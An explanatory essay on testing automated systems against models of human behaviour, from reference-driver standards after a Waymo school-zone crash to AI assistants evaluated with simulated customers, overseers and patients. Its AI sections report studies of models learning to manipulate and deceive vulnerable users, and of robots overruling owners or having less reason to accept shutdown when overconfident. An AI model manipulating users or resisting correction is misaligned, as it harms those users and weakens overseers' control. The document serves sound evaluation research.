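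A careful driver would also have had reasons to slow down. NHTSA (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to the NTSB, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, from the local news site Santa Monica Next, argues that the car was probably exceeding a 15 mph school limit moments before the crash. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph area, so the car was well within the limit at impact.

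Waymo's comparison could still be true, but it covers only what happened after the child appeared. If a regulator accepts only this kind of comparison, the developer gets no credit for making its car slow down near a school, because the modelled human is also driving slowly.

### Whether a good driver is the right standard

The best argument for a reference driver is that it separates crashes caused by bad driving from those that are physically unavoidable. A rule against all collisions would either fail every car or force cars to crawl. People already accept the risk of sharing roads with competent drivers, so they seem to have little reason to reject a machine that does at least as well in every situation, particularly if it replaces drivers who do worse. A reference driver also gives engineers a definite target, and outsiders can rerun the calculation.

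But the standard can excuse harm that a machine could easily prevent. In the crossing example, when a pedestrian steps out 0.8 seconds ahead of the car, Policy A hits them at about 21 km/h. A driver with the CCDM's 1.15-second delay would hit them at the full 30 km/h, before starting to brake. By that comparison, the crash was unpreventable and Policy A did well, even though Policy B would have avoided it. Regulation 157 does not apply its model to pedestrians in this way, but any reference driver that starts responding only at the moment of danger has the same flaw.

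It also lets the harm fall on the person who made the mistake. That may be fair when an adult swerves across a motorway without looking, but it is much less fair to a nine-year-old, whom nobody expects to judge traffic like an adult. Drivers near schools are supposed to allow for children's mistakes, so a standard based on a good driver should include that allowance. Many disputes about whether a car must protect unreasonable people would be easier to resolve if the modelled driver slowed down wherever a careful driver does.

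### What would settle the choice

Part of the disagreement is about whether a reference driver behaves like a careful person. Researchers can test this, but 38 cut-ins are too few. To show with 95% confidence that a model crashes in fewer than 1% of the emergencies that attentive people survive, they would need about 300 such emergencies in which the model never crashes. They would need a separate set for each kind of situation, including children who run out from behind parked cars. Olleja and colleagues also want tests on real crashes, which would show the limits of even attentive drivers.

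Researchers could also film streets outside schools at drop-off time to measure how fast careful drivers pass double-parked cars when children are nearby. Regulators could then start the reference driver at that speed, 100 or 200 metres before the conflict, instead of copying the speed of the tested car. Waymo's comparison was fair if careful drivers pass that school in Santa Monica at 17 mph, but it favoured Waymo if they pass at 12 mph.

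These measurements would not settle how careful a driver the law should require. Slowing from 17 to 13 mph over 200 metres adds about 8 seconds to a journey. Outside a school in the morning, that seems a small delay to accept to protect a child who runs out, even if many human drivers would not slow down. On every street in a city, the same rule would add a lot to journey times. Elected governments are better placed than manufacturers to decide how much delay to accept for safety, and under the new global rules they could do so by publishing the approach speeds and reaction times that a safety case must assume.

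## AI assistants tested on simulated users and overseers

Developers can make an AI assistant cautious by having it ask a person before it acts. There is usually time for this when software books flights or edits files, unlike when a child runs in front of a self-driving car. Whether asking makes the assistant safe depends on how well people judge its proposals, so testers need a model of human behaviour here too, both for those judgments and to simulate the people the assistant talks to.

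### When an agent should let a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single choice. A robot wants whatever is best for its owner but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the owner either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 4 on average (7 − 3). Deferring to an owner who always judged correctly would yield 7, because the owner would allow the good action and stop the bad one. If the owner errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 7(1 − *e*) − 3*e*, or 7 − 10*e*. Deferring therefore yields more than acting at once only if *e* is below 0.3.

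When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot benefits from asking its owner only if the owner errs less often than the robot would by acting without asking. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, the owner would have to err less than 1% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for its owner to decide whether to switch it off, provided the owner is perfectly rational. With a less rational owner, a robot that is certain of what the owner wants has no reason to wait. They give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

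The choice with the highest average benefit is not always the safest. If *e* is 0.4, deferring yields only 3, so a robot that maximises its owner's average benefit acts without asking. The bad action then goes ahead in 30% of cases, compared with 12% if the robot defers, so a tester who counts only harm would want it to defer. The type of error also matters. If the owner approves everything, a robot that defers would pass a test that checked only whether it asked, but deferring yields 4 and the bad action goes ahead in 30% of cases, the same as if the robot had never asked.

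The paper also considers a noisily rational owner, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With a rationality coefficient (*β*) of 0.2, the owner errs 12% of the time when the stakes are ±10 and 45% of the time when they are ±1. A robot that is 70% sure would ask about the important action and go ahead with the trivial one. The benefit of this policy depends on people judging important proposals more accurately than trivial ones. A change to a hospital's software may be important and very hard to check, and a model that derives errors from people's limits would predict more mistakes in such a case.

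### Obedience with a faulty model of the owner

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives many orders and infers from them what its owner wants. They prove that if the owner sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of the owner does better on average than one that always obeys. The less rational the owner is, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling mistakes, although it also learns what the owner wants more slowly.

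If its model is wrong, the robot may overrule correct orders, such as the owner's pushes on the household robot's arm in the earlier example. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model leaves out something the owner cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the robot more obedient.

The paper suggests that the robot should act on whichever goal makes the owner's orders so far most probable. Such a robot follows the first order if any goal on its list would make that order the best one. It acts the same way even if its designers have misjudged how rational the owner is. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

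*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) warns that a robot has less reason to let itself be switched off if it is too sure of what its owner wants and knows that the owner is irrational. This problem could grow over time, because every order the robot observes may make it more certain. Designers who want the robot to keep deferring to its owner would therefore need a rule that applies even when the robot calculates that acting is better.

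Such a rule can also cause harm, since people sometimes give dangerous orders. *When Robots Say No* (2025) presents a benchmark of such orders. In one example, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate that exceeds the robot's rated limit, and the robot could refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. The benchmark includes a robot that obeys every order, to measure the harm obedience causes. If the simulated supervisors gave only safe orders, that robot would look faultless.

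### A language model as the customer

Testing an assistant that talks to people usually requires a whole conversation. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues have one language model play a customer of a shop or an airline, while the agent under test plays customer service. The customer model receives private instructions, such as which order to change and what to accept instead. The agent has a rulebook and tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct result.

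In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks. Agents have improved since then. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, GLM-5.2 completes 98% of the telecom tasks. A successor, τ²-bench, also lets the simulated user act on the system it shares with the agent, for example by changing a phone setting.

The simulated customer controls much of the test's difficulty. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that the simulated customer determines when the agent receives each piece of information. The benchmark scores how closely simulated users follow their instructions, and distinguishes this from realism. A simulated customer could follow every instruction and still be far clearer and more patient than most people.

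Changing only the model that plays the customer can change whether an agent passes a test. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. It completed 67.0% with one customer model and 75.9% with another, so it would fail a 70% requirement with the first and pass with the second. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 completed between 16 and 24 of 60 tasks, depending on which of four simulated users it worked with.

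### Real people in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that played the customer instead, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The 63.6% figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

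These simulated customers, which the researchers call an "easy mode", give complete information early, stay polite and rarely push back. This is close to assuming that people choose well, with even less error than a noise-rational model normally includes.

Seshadri's team gave 18 retail tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose the tasks so that GPT-4o's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%, and its average with American participants was 45.2%.

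| Measure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite messages (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Tasks with wrong or missing information in the agent's replies (Seshadri and colleagues) | 31.4% | 12.2–23.6% |
| Failures caused by the agent (Seshadri and colleagues) | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Failures caused by the customer (Seshadri and colleagues) | 40.0% | 62.2% |

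The message figures come from conversations in which GPT-4o played the customer, and the ranges cover different groups of people. A developer who studied only the failures with simulated customers would concentrate on the agent's mistakes. The failures with human customers suggest working on misunderstandings, for example by having the agent confirm what the customer wants. The evidence on causes comes from only 45 failed conversations of each kind, which the researchers classified by hand.

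Tests with simulated customers also did not show differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of standard English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

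Some of the other gaps may be partly due to chance. On the hardest tasks, the agent failed all five simulated runs but succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with Americans. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so the simulated score of zero was probably too low. The gap is harder to explain by chance on tasks with 60% simulated success, where the agent succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts with people.

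In both studies, the participants were also playing a role. Someone returning their own shoes knows which pair they mean, but a participant following written instructions may misread them. Some failures the researchers attribute to customers might therefore not occur in a real shop.

The pass criterion can also measure the wrong result, a problem that more realistic simulated customers would not fix. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed.

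### Simulated users fitted to real conversations

One response is to train the simulated user on what people have written. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* because models trained as helpful assistants are poor at simulating users, and better assistants are even poorer at it. GPT-4o's score in simulated coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when their purpose-built model played the user.

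A lower score is not necessarily more accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested an agent with this user model and three other specialised ones, and it did worse with all four than with people. They attribute this mainly to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. The user model from Naous's team sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Making simulated users sound more human can also make the test less accurate. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several simulation methods with 483 of the human τ-bench conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a personality, the agent's success rate differed from the human figure by 21 points. Adding personalities from a method called PPol gave the highest score on a measure of natural behaviour but increased the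 error to 34 points. The paper's own method, CUE, reduced the error to 12 points. With GPT 5.4 Mini as the customer, CUE was no better than using no personality.

PPol was nevertheless useful for training. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), which introduced PPol, reports that agents trained with PPol's personalities succeeded 23% more often with live users than the default agents did. A varied set of difficult customers may teach an agent useful habits even if the mix of customers is wrong for estimating a success rate.

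Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, isolated the effect of the simulated user on training. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing language model beat the original assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. The copy trained with a user model fitted to real conversations beat it in 58.1%. The first copy had learned to satisfy its simulated user, much as some driving planners learn to exploit passive simulated drivers.

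### Whether the ranking of assistants survives

A benchmark that scores every assistant 14 points too high could still identify the best one. To check whether it does, researchers need several assistants that have all worked with real users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared nine agents that help people make things such as websites and games. They ranked the agents by users' reactions in about 1,000 real sessions per agent, then had six simulated users rank them.

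*Kendall's τ* measured how closely the agent rankings from real and simulated users agreed. It is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulated user scored 0.67, which means it reversed 6 pairs if there were no ties. Another scored 0.44, or 10 reversals, although it imitated real users' behaviour better overall. The same language model classified the real and simulated reactions, so any bias towards particular agents could have made the two rankings look more alike.

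The reversals happen partly because simulated users accept poor work. In one session, a user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the image files, while another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Like the owner who approves everything, this user accepted the work without checking it.

Simulation is still a reasonable way to compare assistants that differ greatly. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing, and found that simulated users with detailed profiles agreed fairly well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.7). The simulated user with the best ranking in the nine-agent comparison also came from that project.

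Assistants of similar quality are harder to rank with simulated users. *AutoSim* (2026) compared its ranking of twelve conversational search systems with one by the US standards agency NIST, and found a Kendall's τ of 0.66. Among the six systems closest in quality, τ was 0.33 in one year's data and 0.87 in the next. Developers therefore need real users more when choosing between two similar assistants than when only eliminating bad ones.

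Convincing dialogue is weak evidence that a simulated user will judge code as a real user would. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators tried to pick the real user from pairs of coding sessions and chose the simulated one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. The annotators judged who seemed human, so the result doesn't show whether the simulated users would reject the same faulty code as real users.

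### Users who are easy to manipulate

An average score can hide severe harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

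If a tester samples 100 users from that population, there is a 13% chance that none is vulnerable. A larger sample would almost certainly include some, but a model that manipulated every vulnerable user would still pass if the test allowed harm in up to 5% of conversations. The random sample of pedestrians in the zebra-crossing study had the same weakness. Testers can avoid this by deliberately including vulnerable users and reporting the results for those users separately.

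The experiments show that training a model on user approval can produce targeted manipulation. They don't show how often this happens with real users, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would approve. The models were also from 2024 or earlier, and later tests have examined newer chatbots directly.

*SIM-VAIL*, described in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), combines five psychological vulnerabilities with different user intentions and has the resulting characters talk to nine chatbots. Automated judges score the risk at each turn. The characters may be distressed without being hostile, but the test is adversarial because its designers chose them to put chatbots under stress. The paper says they are not calibrated copies of real patients. SIM-VAIL can therefore find dangerous replies but cannot estimate how many people will receive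 them.

*SimAI* (2026) uses psychological network models to simulate how a user's state changes over long conversations, including ones that may reinforce delusions. The simulated user is closer to a cognitive model because its behaviour follows from a theory of the person, so the results depend on whether that theory is clinically sound.

Experts have often found simulated patients believable. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine people familiar with treating addiction rated the simulated patients well above the midpoint for realism. Clinicians also found the simulated users in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) highly realistic. The automated judge in that early version of VERA-MH was more lenient than the clinicians, but the clinicians' own ratings were inconsistent.

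A later paper, *VERA-MH* (2026), questions what these realism ratings mean. Clinicians know how patients talk in therapy, but people are usually more direct with chatbots. A simulated patient could also seem realistic because it fits a stereotype. An assistant tested with such patients might miss a crisis in someone who describes it differently.

### Users and overseers who learn

In τ-bench, each simulated customer starts with no memory of earlier conversations, but real customers can learn what works and tell others. Suppose a shop's assistant wrongly grants a refund whenever someone says that a manager has approved it. If 1 in 1,000 customers says this during testing, the loss is small, but if the trick spreads to 1 in 5 customers, the same assistant costs the shop 200 times as much. A strategic test would let simulated customers try again, remember what worked and share it.

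Overseers can also adapt to the assistant. Suppose checking a proposal takes one minute and a bad proposal takes an hour to repair. Checking every proposal saves time only if more than 1 in 60 is bad. Once an assistant becomes more reliable than that, a busy person has a reason to approve everything without checking. In the off-switch game, *e* would then depend on the robot's record, and an error rate measured in the first week could be far too low a year later.

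### What tests with real people can settle

Researchers can safely measure an overseer's error rate in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the assistant's working environment. They could give people a year's worth of the assistant's ordinary proposals with some harmful ones mixed in. If people approved 20 of 100 harmful proposals, the true approval rate for such proposals would probably be between 12% and 28%. The researchers would also need to count how many good proposals people stopped and check whether people approved proposals more automatically over time.

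For customer service, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Distinguishing between assistants with similar success rates would still be expensive. If one succeeds 65% of the time and another 70%, researchers need about 1,400 human conversations with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real customers with their own orders would be better than paid role-players, as long as staff could reverse any mistakes.

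The same experiment would be unethical with people in a mental-health crisis, because it would randomly assign someone with delusions to a chatbot that may reinforce them, and that person may be unable to give meaningful consent. *SimAI* proposes comparing simulated results with conversations in which experts play patients and, where it is ethical, with natural conversations. Past conversations that people have agreed to share could show how they describe a crisis. But these would leave out people who refuse to share or who never return, and would include replies only from the chatbots people happened to use.

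Until better evidence exists, failures in these tests are more informative than passes. If a chatbot encourages a simulated user to stop taking medication, its developers have good reason to fix the reply even if the simulated user is unrealistic. But the developers can't tell from good replies to every simulated user how the chatbot will respond to a real person who hides the problem for the first hour.
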